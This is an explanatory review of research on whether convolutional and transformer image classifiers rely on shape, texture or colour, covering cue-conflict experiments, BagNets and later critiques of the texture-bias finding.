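# Shape, texture and colour in deep networks: which visual features they learn, and whether they can be made to learn harder ones

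## What do shape, texture and complexity mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. The leading classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps, called layers, whose numerical settings (weights) come from training on labelled examples. The usual training collection is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the network usually studied is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. Training scores only the label, so a network could learn to identify a cat from the colour of its coat, its fur, its ears, its outline or perhaps the sofa underneath it. High accuracy does not reveal which of these features the network uses, but a network that relies on the sofa may fail when the cat is somewhere else.

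### From pixels to a label

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. Its input is a grid of numbers, usually 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, say 3 × 3 pixels, across this grid, and at every position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. If the weights are positive on the left side of the window and negative on the right, the sum is large wherever a light region borders a darker one to its right, so the output is a map of where that kind of edge occurs. A layer has many such windows, each with its own weights, and the network then applies a simple rule to their outputs, typically setting negative numbers to zero. The next layer does the same to the resulting maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those. Some layers move the window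 several positions at a time, which shrinks the maps. At the end, ResNet-50 averages each map over all positions, and a last layer turns the averages into one score per class. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Each number in these maps depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. The region grows with depth: one layer of 3 × 3 windows covers 3 pixels across, two cover 5, three cover 7. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general rule for a network with a single path from input to output,

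$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the window width in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions by which layer $i$ moves its window at each step. If the first of the three layers moves two pixels at a time, the field widens from 7 pixels to 11. For complete networks the same authors calculate 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16, two older convolutional networks, and 483 for ResNet-50, which is more than twice the width of the image.

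ResNet-50's architecture therefore allows it to use the whole outline of a cat, but the nominal size of its receptive field overstates how much of the image has a substantial influence on the output. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field reach the output along more paths than pixels near the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, for simplified networks, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The nominal width grows in proportion to the number of layers $n$, but the effective width, which covers the pixels with substantial influence, grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Training widens the effective field by an amount that depends on the task.

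*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 altered to limit the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 image. If a cat fills the frame, a patch that size can hold an ear or an eye but not the head.

A vision transformer, the main alternative to a convolutional network, cuts the image into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. Every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer on, but the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours, whereas a convolutional network has this built in (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*).

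### The cues in a photograph of a cat

Psychologists and computer scientists use the word "feature" for different things. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) draws a distinction worth adopting between cues, which are properties of an image that help to identify its class, and features, which a network computes in response to cues. For example, a cat's ginger colour is a cue, and a unit inside the network that gives a high value for ginger patches is a feature.

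Colour is the easiest cue to isolate, since converting the photograph to greyscale removes it and leaves nearly everything else. Texture is a pattern whose local statistics stay the same across a region. Small samples of a cat's flank look much alike because they have the same density of hairs and spacing of stripes, even though the individual hairs are in different places. Local shape means contours and parts that fit inside a small patch, such as the triangle of an ear or the slit of a pupil. Global shape is the outline of the whole animal and the arrangement of its parts, such as the ears on top of the head and the head and tail at opposite ends of the body. Cutting the photograph into tiles and shuffling them would preserve the colour, the fur texture and most of the local shape, but destroy the global shape.

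There is no sharp border between texture and local shape. As the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale." A single stripe on a tabby's flank has a definite shape, but thirty stripes side by side form a texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture statistically, so they include images of many bottles packed together as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has a shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) also counts surface noise and small repeated units as texture. One of its test sets consists of large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the "shape" and the "texture" are both letters, at different sizes.

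An experiment's result can therefore depend on where the experimenter draws the line between shape and texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define texture by repetition and fine surface detail, and they remove shape by shuffling tiles. They treat a 3 × 3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, as removing global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, as removing local shape too. But a 37-pixel tile is slightly larger than the biggest BagNet patch, so much of what a BagNet can use, such as an eye or a beak, may survive the shuffle intact. The two papers thus use "local" for different ranges of sizes.

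### Preference, reliance and decodability

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating three measurements as one.

A network's preference is the cue its answer follows when cues point to different classes. The standard test uses cue-conflict images, such as a cat's shape filled with elephant skin. The standard score, shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape class divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture class. Answers that match neither are not counted.

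Reliance is how much a network needs a cue to classify ordinary images. Burgert and colleagues remove one cue at a time, by converting images to greyscale, smoothing them or shuffling their parts, and compare accuracy before and after. If accuracy barely changes, the network can do without that cue. These operations don't separate the cues as cleanly as the definitions do, since smoothing away fur also softens some contours.

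A property of an image is decodable if it can be predicted from the network's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the image. The usual test, described in *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), is to freeze the network, feed it images whose shape, texture and colour are known, and train a single linear layer to predict one of those properties from the activations. If the layer predicts it well, the information is present in an accessible form, but the network may not use it to choose a label. The information may not even come from training, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour, shape and texture well above chance from untrained networks with random weights.

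Tests of reliance, preference and decodability can give different results for the same network. Suppose a network can recognise cats equally well from fur alone or ears alone. Blurring the fur does not reduce accuracy, because the ears remain, and neither does hiding the ears, so a test that removes one cue at a time finds no reliance on either. The network must still assign a label to an image with cat ears and dog fur, and that label is counted as a preference. A linear decoder may easily recover both cues.

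Real networks show the same divergence. Geirhos and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images, and 78 per cent of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture class matched the texture. Burgert and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with a basic recipe. It kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent after the fine shuffle that disrupts local shape. Hermann and colleagues decoded the shape class of cue-conflict images from a third ResNet-50's late activations with 66 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives about 6 per cent. This architecture, after standard training, can fairly be called "texture-biased", "dependent on local shape" and a network that "contains shape information".

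### Two senses of "complex"

People often call shape a harder cue than colour or texture. This can mean two things, and researchers have a measure for each.

The first concerns the step from a cue to the label. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one class to another. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a cue's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces this boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the cue allows. They give the informal example of telling white swans from bears. Colour needs little more than one cut between light and dark and fails only for polar bears, while shape could be right almost every time but needs a more intricate boundary. In their artificial data, the pieces can be counted exactly: two classes in separate bands along a line need one threshold,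 and two classes that alternate over five bands need four. Shah and colleagues built these data to study simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and ignore harder ones.

The second sense concerns the step from pixels to a feature. Hermann and Lampinen measure difficulty by the smallest network that can extract the feature: a single linear layer is enough for an easy one, while a hard one, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, needs at least one layer in between. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, turn the idea into a score for features of a real network. They extracted 10,000 features from the layer just before the output of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and asked, for each one, how early in the network a linear decoder could already recover it:

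$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_{\mathcal V}\big(f_\ell(x) \to z\big)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for image $x$, $f_\ell(x)$ denotes the activations at layer $\ell$, and $I_{\mathcal V}$ is the information about $z$ that a linear decoder can get from them. $K$ is low for a feature that is available from the first layers on and high for one that appears only at the end. The restriction to a linear decoder is essential because a useful measure of complexity has to reflect how hard the information is to extract. Encrypting a photograph of a cat destroys none of its information in the classical sense, but it makes the cat much harder to find.

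Sky, sea, plain lines and blurred backgrounds came out as simple, while ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers came out as complex. Small, local features can therefore be complex, since a whisker fits inside a small patch but belongs to the most complex group. The result covers only one network. It also assumes that each layer encodes its information in the form that best suits a linear decoder, and the score overstates complexity where this assumption fails.

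A feature can be complex in one sense and simple in the other. A network needs many layers to detect an ear, but one threshold on the resulting feature separates cats from cars fairly well. Average brightness takes almost no computation, but a label that alternated over five bands of brightness would need four thresholds.

Whether a cue is a bad one depends on the images a network is later given, not on either kind of simplicity. Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the training data, as photographs of cows on a beach do for a network trained on cows in pasture. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in training but fails on out-of-distribution data. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a small network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the frame, and its accuracy fell to chance once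 the positions changed. Shortcuts can also be complex. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, for example by averaging their probabilities, and it helps most when the networks make different mistakes.

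### Two hypotheses and a human comparison

By the late 2010s there were two competing accounts of what convolutional networks learn from ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues named the shape and texture hypotheses. According to the shape hypothesis, early layers detect edges, middle layers assemble the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and late layers recognise the object as a combination of parts. The evidence for this included pictures of what late units respond to, which often show object parts, and a 2017 experiment by Ritter and colleagues in which networks grouped objects more readily by shape than by colour. According to the texture hypothesis, textures matter more to these networks than global shapes do. The evidence for this is that a simple classifier given only a network's texture statistics loses hardly any accuracy, and that standard networks do badly on sketches,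 which keep the shape but remove the texture. BagNets, which classify images from 33-pixel patches without using the patches' positions, also support this hypothesis. They place the correct class among their five best guesses for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A network that relies on shape more than colour may still rely on texture more than shape. Poor results on sketches may reflect only how little sketches resemble the training photographs, a confound that Geirhos and colleagues point out. The success of BagNets shows that ImageNet images can largely be classified without global shape, but this reflects the photographs as much as any network. It also leaves open whether the useful patches contain textures, such as fur, or local shapes, such as beaks. Local shape does not fit neatly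 under either hypothesis, and removing it harmed performance the most in the 2025 tests by Burgert and colleagues.

The human standard in this debate comes from research on how children learn words. In 1988 Landau, Smith and Jones reported that children from about the age of two apply a new noun to other objects of the same shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) describes the procedure. The experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it an invented name such as "dax", and then presents other objects that each match the first in only one respect: shape, size, colour or texture. When asked which of these is also a dax, children pick the one with the same shape more often than chance. Psychologists call this the shape bias and link it to how quickly children then learn nouns. Researchers who test networks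 borrowed the term, but in their usual test the network has to name a familiar category, and the conflicting texture covers the background as well as the object. The child sees or handles an unfamiliar object whose texture stops at its edge.

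## Do convolutional networks follow texture when it conflicts with shape?

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat, so a correct label doesn't show whether a network used shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues made images in which the two cues indicate different labels, and tested human observers and four convolutional networks on them. They released the paper in 2018 and presented it at a conference in 2019, and their test became the standard one in the field.

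### Making images with conflicting cues

The experiment uses 16 everyday categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For each category, the researchers collected ten photographs of a single object on a white background and three photographs of a texture, for a total of 160 object images and 48 texture images. They replaced any source image that one or more of the four networks misclassified, because a network that cannot recognise elephant skin on its own could fail to answer "elephant" for a cat covered in that skin even if it relies more on texture than on shape.

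They then merged the images by style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016. It uses the activations of a trained convolutional network. From the object photograph, the method keeps the activations together with their positions, which record roughly what is where. From the texture photograph it keeps only a summary. For every pair of maps $i$ and $j$ in a layer, it multiplies their values at each position $p$ and adds up the products:

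$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Here $F_i(p)$ is the value of map $i$ at position $p$. Because the sum runs over all positions, $G$ records which features occur together but not where. An algorithm then iteratively adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble those of the cat and its $G$ resembles that of the elephant skin. The result has the contours of a cat and the texture of elephant skin everywhere, including the background.

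The source images allow 7,680 combinations, too many for one sitting. The researchers therefore made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture.

Ten people viewed the whole set. In each trial they saw a small square to fix their gaze on, then the image, then a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds, and had one and a half seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The paper's main text gives the viewing time for the image as 300 milliseconds, but the appendix gives 200, and its total of 2,200 milliseconds per trial fits only the shorter time. The noise pattern limits feedback between stages of human visual processing, which makes the comparison fairer to networks whose signals run only from input to output.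 The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. They asked observers to click on the category they saw and guess if unsure, and included the sentence "There is no right or wrong answer". The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their answers were mapped to the 16 categories, with "tabby cat" becoming "cat".

### The score and the results

If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape category and $n_t$ the number that match the texture category, then

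$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 conflict images and gives 12 shape answers, 48 texture answers and 40 answers that match neither. Shape bias counts only the 60 answers that match shape or texture, so it is 12/60, or 20 per cent. A network with 2 shape answers, 8 texture answers and 90 others would get the same score. This matters for the real data because a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

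| | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The percentages are shares of the answers that matched one of the two cues. People almost always gave the shape category, while all four networks gave the texture category more often than the shape category. One of the paper's examples is a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 assigned the original cat photograph a probability of 71.1 per cent for "tabby cat". For the merged image, it gave 63.9 per cent to "Indian elephant", 26.4 per cent to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6 per cent to "black swan", leaving about 0.1 per cent for all other categories, including every kind of cat.

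The networks also differ a good deal from one another. AlexNet, the oldest of the four, is fairly close to an even split, while VGG-16 gives nearly five texture answers for every shape answer. Three further networks, one very deep, one very wide and one very compact, also had a texture bias, so the result is not peculiar to the first four.

Two control experiments changed the instructions. Ten new observers had to ignore the textures and report the shape, and they answered almost exactly as observers had under neutral instructions. Another ten had to ignore the shapes and report the texture but still showed a substantial shape bias, so people apparently find it very hard to disregard shape even when they try.

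A third control replaced the style-transfer images with object silhouettes cut from texture photographs, on a white background. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated in them. Even so, the size of a network's texture bias evidently depends on how the experimenter creates the conflict.

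### Taking the texture away

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether networks could recognise objects without their texture, using the same 160 object photographs. Converting the photographs to greyscale made no difference to people or networks. When the researchers filled in the objects with black to make silhouettes, the networks' accuracy fell far below people's, and the gap was even wider for line drawings produced by an edge detector.

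These results seem to favour the texture hypothesis, but the researchers did not rely on them, because silhouettes and line drawings, like sketches, look unlike the training photographs. The researchers instead used style transfer, which produces images whose statistics are closer to those of natural photographs.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) showed 40 outline drawings to AlexNet and to VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. People named the drawings easily. Neither network's first choice was right for any of them, and the correct label was among VGG-19's five best guesses for only two. For 14 of the 40 drawings, VGG-19's first or second choice was "envelope", probably because thin black lines on white resemble the photographs of addressed envelopes in its training data. The network may therefore have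 failed because it does not use outlines, or because black lines on a white page are a strong cue for something else.

Silhouettes gave better results, but the results depended on colour. VGG-19's five best guesses included the right label for 20 of 40 black silhouettes on white, but for only nine when the same silhouettes were red and seven when they were white on black. For example, it recognised a black cannon, but its guesses for a red one included "fire engine". The contours were identical in all three versions, so accuracy on silhouettes depends on more than how well a network uses shape.

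### Swapped surfaces and scrambled parts

Baker and colleagues also ran their own conflict test. They filled 40 silhouettes, half animals and half man-made objects, with the surface of something else: a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes, an airplane with otter fur. VGG-19 could assign each image any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The network's first choice matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. It matched neither for the other 31, including the furry airplane, which it labelled a hatchet. The formula of Geirhos and colleagues gives a shape bias of 56 per cent, but nine answers are too few for that percentage to mean much. Comparing the probabilities of the two labels uses all 40 images, and the texture label was more probable in 23 of them. The shape label was more probable in 14 of the 20 images of man-made objects, but in only three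 of the 20 images of animals.

This experiment is weaker evidence for a texture preference than later accounts suggest. The follow-up paper *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* says that the networks classified by texture when the cues conflicted, but VGG-19 mostly gave a label that fitted neither cue. The results may differ from those of Geirhos and colleagues because of the images. A filled silhouette keeps only the outer contour, whereas style transfer preserves some inner contours and spreads the texture over the whole frame. The number of labels, 1,000 instead of 16, may also contribute to the difference.

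Baker and colleagues suggest that networks do better on man-made objects than on animals because they respond to pieces of contour but not to their arrangement. The claw of a hammer or the thin tubes of a trombone are enough to identify the object, but the legs and backs of many animals look alike up close, and only the proportions of the whole body tell them apart.

To test this, the researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly and altered each in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall outline but kept most of the local contours. In the other they kept the outline and gave it a saw-toothed edge. VGG-19's top five guesses included the right label for five of the six scrambled figures but for none of the saw-toothed ones. People who saw the figures for one second did better on the saw-toothed ones, naming 92 per cent of them and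 23 per cent of the scrambled ones.

The experiment used only six images, and the saw-toothed edge added a misleading cue as well as removing useful ones, since several of the network's answers were curly-haired dogs. It still raises the possibility that a network can depend on contours while making little use of the outline as a whole, which a comparison of only "shape" and "texture" would miss.

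### How far small patches go

BagNets, the altered versions of ResNet-50 that receive only small patches, provide a different kind of evidence. Brendel and Bethge built them by replacing most of the network's 3 × 3 windows with 1 × 1 windows, which do not widen the receptive field. The network turns each patch $x_p$ into a list of 2,048 numbers, $f(x_p)$, and a linear layer with weights $w_c$ turns these into a score for every class $c$. The score for the image is the average over all $N$ patches:

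$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

This sum does not depend on where the patches are in the image, so such a network would give a higher "bicycle" score to five loose wheels than to a photograph of a complete bicycle.

Even so, BagNets classify ImageNet photographs well. In the evaluation by Geirhos and colleagues, their top five guesses included the correct class for 70.0 per cent of images with patches 9 pixels wide, 80.3 per cent with 17 pixels and 86.4 per cent with 33 pixels. Brendel and Bethge's own figures for the two larger sizes are slightly higher. With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet matches AlexNet, which can use the whole image.

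Brendel and Bethge tested in several ways whether ordinary networks work similarly. In one test they scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which preserves the summary $G$ but not the arrangement of the parts. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people find many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. However, this test is easy for VGG-16 because the algorithm matches the network's own internal statistics. The algorithm also does not work for ResNet-50.

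In another test, which applies to more architectures, the researchers masked patches spread across an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up evidence from separate patches, the effect of masking them all should equal the sum of the individual effects. This was nearly true for VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this sum, so they combine information from distant parts of the image to some degree.

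In a third test, Brendel and Bethge used the BagNets' scores to find the most informative regions of each image and masked 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels there, about an eighth of the picture. The probability that ResNet-50 assigned to its original answer fell to between 0.26 and 0.29 on average, depending on the BagNet. When they instead chose the squares with four standard methods that have access to ResNet-50's internal workings, the probability fell only to between 0.38 and 0.55. The patches that a BagNet relies on are evidently important for an ordinary ResNet-50 as well.

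The most informative patches did not always contain texture. The strongest evidence was the beak for a flamingo, the place where the suit meets the neck for a groom, and the lettering for a book jacket.

### Earlier evidence for shape

Two earlier studies seem to contradict these results. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, gave three networks coloured line drawings of 61 common objects, then greyscale versions, then black silhouettes. Accuracy was 80 to 90 per cent on the coloured drawings, about 15 points lower on the greyscale versions, and about another 30 points lower on the silhouettes. The networks still identified roughly 40 per cent of the silhouettes, whereas guessing among the 61 permitted labels would give less than 2 per cent. They must have used the contours, because the silhouettes contained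 no other information about the objects.

But the silhouettes had no competing texture, so the test measured whether shape is enough for recognition when it is the only cue. A network can pass it and still follow texture whenever both are present. The short list of labels also helped. When Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 with 1,000 possible labels, its first choice was correct for 12 of 40 silhouettes.

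In a second experiment, Kubilius and colleagues compared networks with human judgements of similarity. They used nine unfamiliar shapes that varied independently in proportions (tall, square or wide) and character (spiky, smooth or block-like). People group these shapes by character, and the networks' late activations grouped them the same way. The researchers took this as a sign of human-like shape perception. However, a network that responds to local contours would also be expected to group the shapes this way, because a small patch can show spikiness but not the proportions of the whole object.

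In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted a test that psychologists use with children. They showed the Inception network a probe image and two alternatives, one with the same shape but a different colour and one with the same colour but a different shape. In one set, the probe was a silver tuning fork and the alternatives were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. They counted the alternative whose late activations were closer to the probe's as the network's choice. Inception chose the shape match in 68 per cent of cases with photographs from a child-development laboratory and in 97 per cent with pictures from the web.

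Ritter and colleagues called this a shape bias, but their score compares shape with colour, not texture, so it does not contradict the result of Geirhos and colleagues. Even the bias towards shape over colour is hard to attribute to global shape, since two tuning forks share prongs and a smooth metal surface as well as an outline.

They trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies had almost the same accuracy, but their shape bias on the laboratory photographs had a mean of 63 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points. Geirhos and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each standard network. If those networks' scores vary as much between copies, chance could explain the gap between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 in the table above, but not the gap between any of the networks and the human observers.

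### A preference on artificial images

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make images that combine the shape of one familiar category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015 with standard training mostly follow the texture in these images, while people follow the shape. By itself, the experiment shows only which cue is preferred when the two conflict, and in ordinary photographs they nearly always agree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) describes the test as measuring "cue dominance under disagreement", which is different from how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue.

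The odd look of stylised images is probably not the whole explanation. *3DB* (2021), which describes software for testing networks on computer-generated scenes, reports a similar experiment with nearly photorealistic objects. It applied seven kinds of animal skin to eight three-dimensional models. Among images that the network had classified correctly with the normal surface, the change reduced accuracy by 90 to 95 per cent. Surface appearance therefore had a large effect, but the loss of accuracy does not show how often the network named the animal whose skin was used.

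Training can change this preference without changing the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent by training it on images with misleading textures, and they reported that the retrained network coped better with most kinds of image distortion. Because of their paper, convolutional networks were commonly described as biased towards texture for several years, but that description is now disputed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the stylised images do not represent shape and texture cleanly or equally. Burgert and colleagues conclude from tests without cue conflict that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture.

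## Does the conflict test measure what networks rely on?

When style transfer gives an image of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, convolutional networks mostly name the object that the texture comes from. Other groups have reproduced this central result of Geirhos and colleagues, but critics argue that a network that prefers texture in these images may not prefer it in others, and may not need texture to recognise ordinary photographs. Some objections concern the images and others the scoring. Several groups have also built alternative tests, whose results differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the original's.

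### What the conflict images contain

Style transfer treats as "texture" whatever is preserved in a summary of which features occur together in a network's activations. This summary preserves colour and also small contours, because some of the features respond to curves and corners. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat merged with a chair texture that still contains pieces of chair, so a network that classifies the image as a chair may have recognised a chair leg.

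Kim and colleagues tested how well style transfer separates shape from texture. They measured how accurately a range of networks identified each category from the shape and from the texture in the conflict images, and compared this with the networks' accuracy on silhouettes, which show only global shape, and on edge drawings, which also show local shape. If the separation were clean, the shape results should correlate with both kinds of drawing and the texture results with neither. The shape results correlated with the edge drawings but not the silhouettes, and the texture results also correlated somewhat with the drawings. The "shape" in the conflict test therefore seems to be mostly local contour.

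The texture cue is also stronger than the shape cue. The texture covers the background as well as the object, and ResNet-50 averages its last maps over all positions before it assigns a label, so elephant skin contributes to the average everywhere while a cat's outline contributes only along a thin line. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours the texture answer regardless of which cue the network prefers.

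Style transfer also gives the experimenter no control over the mixture of shape and texture. Kim and colleagues show images in which an elephant-skin texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable and a clock texture hides a bear. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in such images. People correctly named 78 per cent of the shapes but only 42 per cent of the textures, so the strong human preference for shape may arise partly because people could not identify the textures.

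### The answer screen and the score

The human observers answered by clicking on one of 16 icons, which looked like silhouettes. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised both the shape and the texture in many images and chosen between them based on the icons. Geirhos and colleagues found a shape bias even in observers told to report the texture, but those observers used the same kind of response screen. The objection applies only to the human results, since the networks were not shown icons.

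Kim and colleagues also object that shape bias, as a ratio, does not show how well a network identifies either shapes or textures. A network that identifies 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures scores the same as one that identifies 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at textures without becoming better at shapes.

The scoring also ignores most of a network's possible outputs. It counts only the ImageNet classes that belong to the 16 categories, so if a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat". With all 1,000 classes allowed, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested classified on average 4 per cent of the conflict images by shape and 21 per cent by texture. With the restriction, they classified 20 per cent by shape and 30 per cent by texture.

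ResNet-50's shape bias is similar with the restricted labels (22 per cent) and the full list (just under 20 per cent), so restricting the labels does not explain its preference for texture. But the network fails to name either the shape or the texture in most of the images.

### Testing networks as children are tested

Tartaglini and colleagues replaced the naming task with the one psychologists use with children. Each trial has three images: an anchor, a second image with the same shape but another texture, and a third with the same texture but another shape. The researchers passed all three through a network and took the activations $a$, $s$ and $t$ from the layer just before the output. If

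$$\cos(a, s) > \cos(a, t)$$

the trial counts as a shape choice, and otherwise as a texture choice. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Every trial yields one of the two answers, so none has to be discarded.

They first applied this procedure to the original conflict images, and ResNet-50 chose the shape in only 2 per cent of trials. They then faded the texture behind the object to white in steps. Every network chose shape more often as the texture faded, and with a completely white background they all chose shape more often than texture. The supervised ResNet-50 chose shape in just over half of trials, the vision transformers in 70 to 80 per cent, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels, using a method called DINO, in nearly 100 per cent. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the original naming procedure for the networks trained with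 labels and found a very similar pattern, so the change came from the background, not the new task.

However, untrained networks with random weights also favoured shape. In these trials the anchor and its shape match had the same outline in the same place, so a network could match them by their overlapping pixels. A second experiment therefore moved the objects to random positions and varied their size. All the networks still chose shape more often than chance, although the preference varied more between networks.

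The third experiment was the closest to the procedure used with children. It combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 unfamiliar textures to make 256 images, and ran 57,600 trials. The preference for shape was weaker here, and some networks favoured texture for the largest objects. When the objects were in random positions, an untrained ResNet-50 performed at chance and the ImageNet-trained one chose shape more often, so training had added some sensitivity to shape.

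Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that networks prefer shape under conditions like those of the child studies. For the standard ResNet-50, a safer conclusion is that its strong texture preference depends on a textured background. Without one, it chose shape in at least 90 per cent of trials when familiar objects were a fifth of their original size and in matching positions, but only slightly more often than texture when they were full size. Shape was also easy to match because both images took it from the same source photograph, whereas a child who calls two different cups by the same name has to generalise further.

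The result also conflicts with two earlier experiments. Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture on a white background and still found a texture bias, though a weaker one. Baker and colleagues found no clear preference for shape in similar images. The images that Tartaglini and colleagues used kept some of the object's inner contours, which those silhouettes lacked. They add that a filled silhouette may contain recognisable parts of whatever supplied the texture.

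### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with the reliance test, using shuffled tiles, smoothed textures and greyscale images. They shuffled a coarse 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a fine 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. To smooth textures, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths fur while largely preserving strong edges.

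The test set contained 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people took part, and each saw any given photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names, written out to avoid the problem with the icons, or clicked "not clear". A network was counted as correct if it assigned the right category a total probability above 0.5.

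| Share of original accuracy kept (%) | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions instead of class labels. The basic ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy when texture was removed as when global shape was removed, and far more with the fine shuffle. People also found the fine shuffle hardest, but they coped with it much better than the network did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. They suggest that the original conflict test may have counted this reliance as reliance on texture.

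The pattern holds for most ImageNet classes. Averaged across all 1,000, a ResNet-50 kept 24 per cent of its accuracy after the fine shuffle and 62 per cent after smoothing. It relied more on local shape than on texture for 88 per cent of the classes. The exceptions include corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, whose repeated patterns survive a shuffle.

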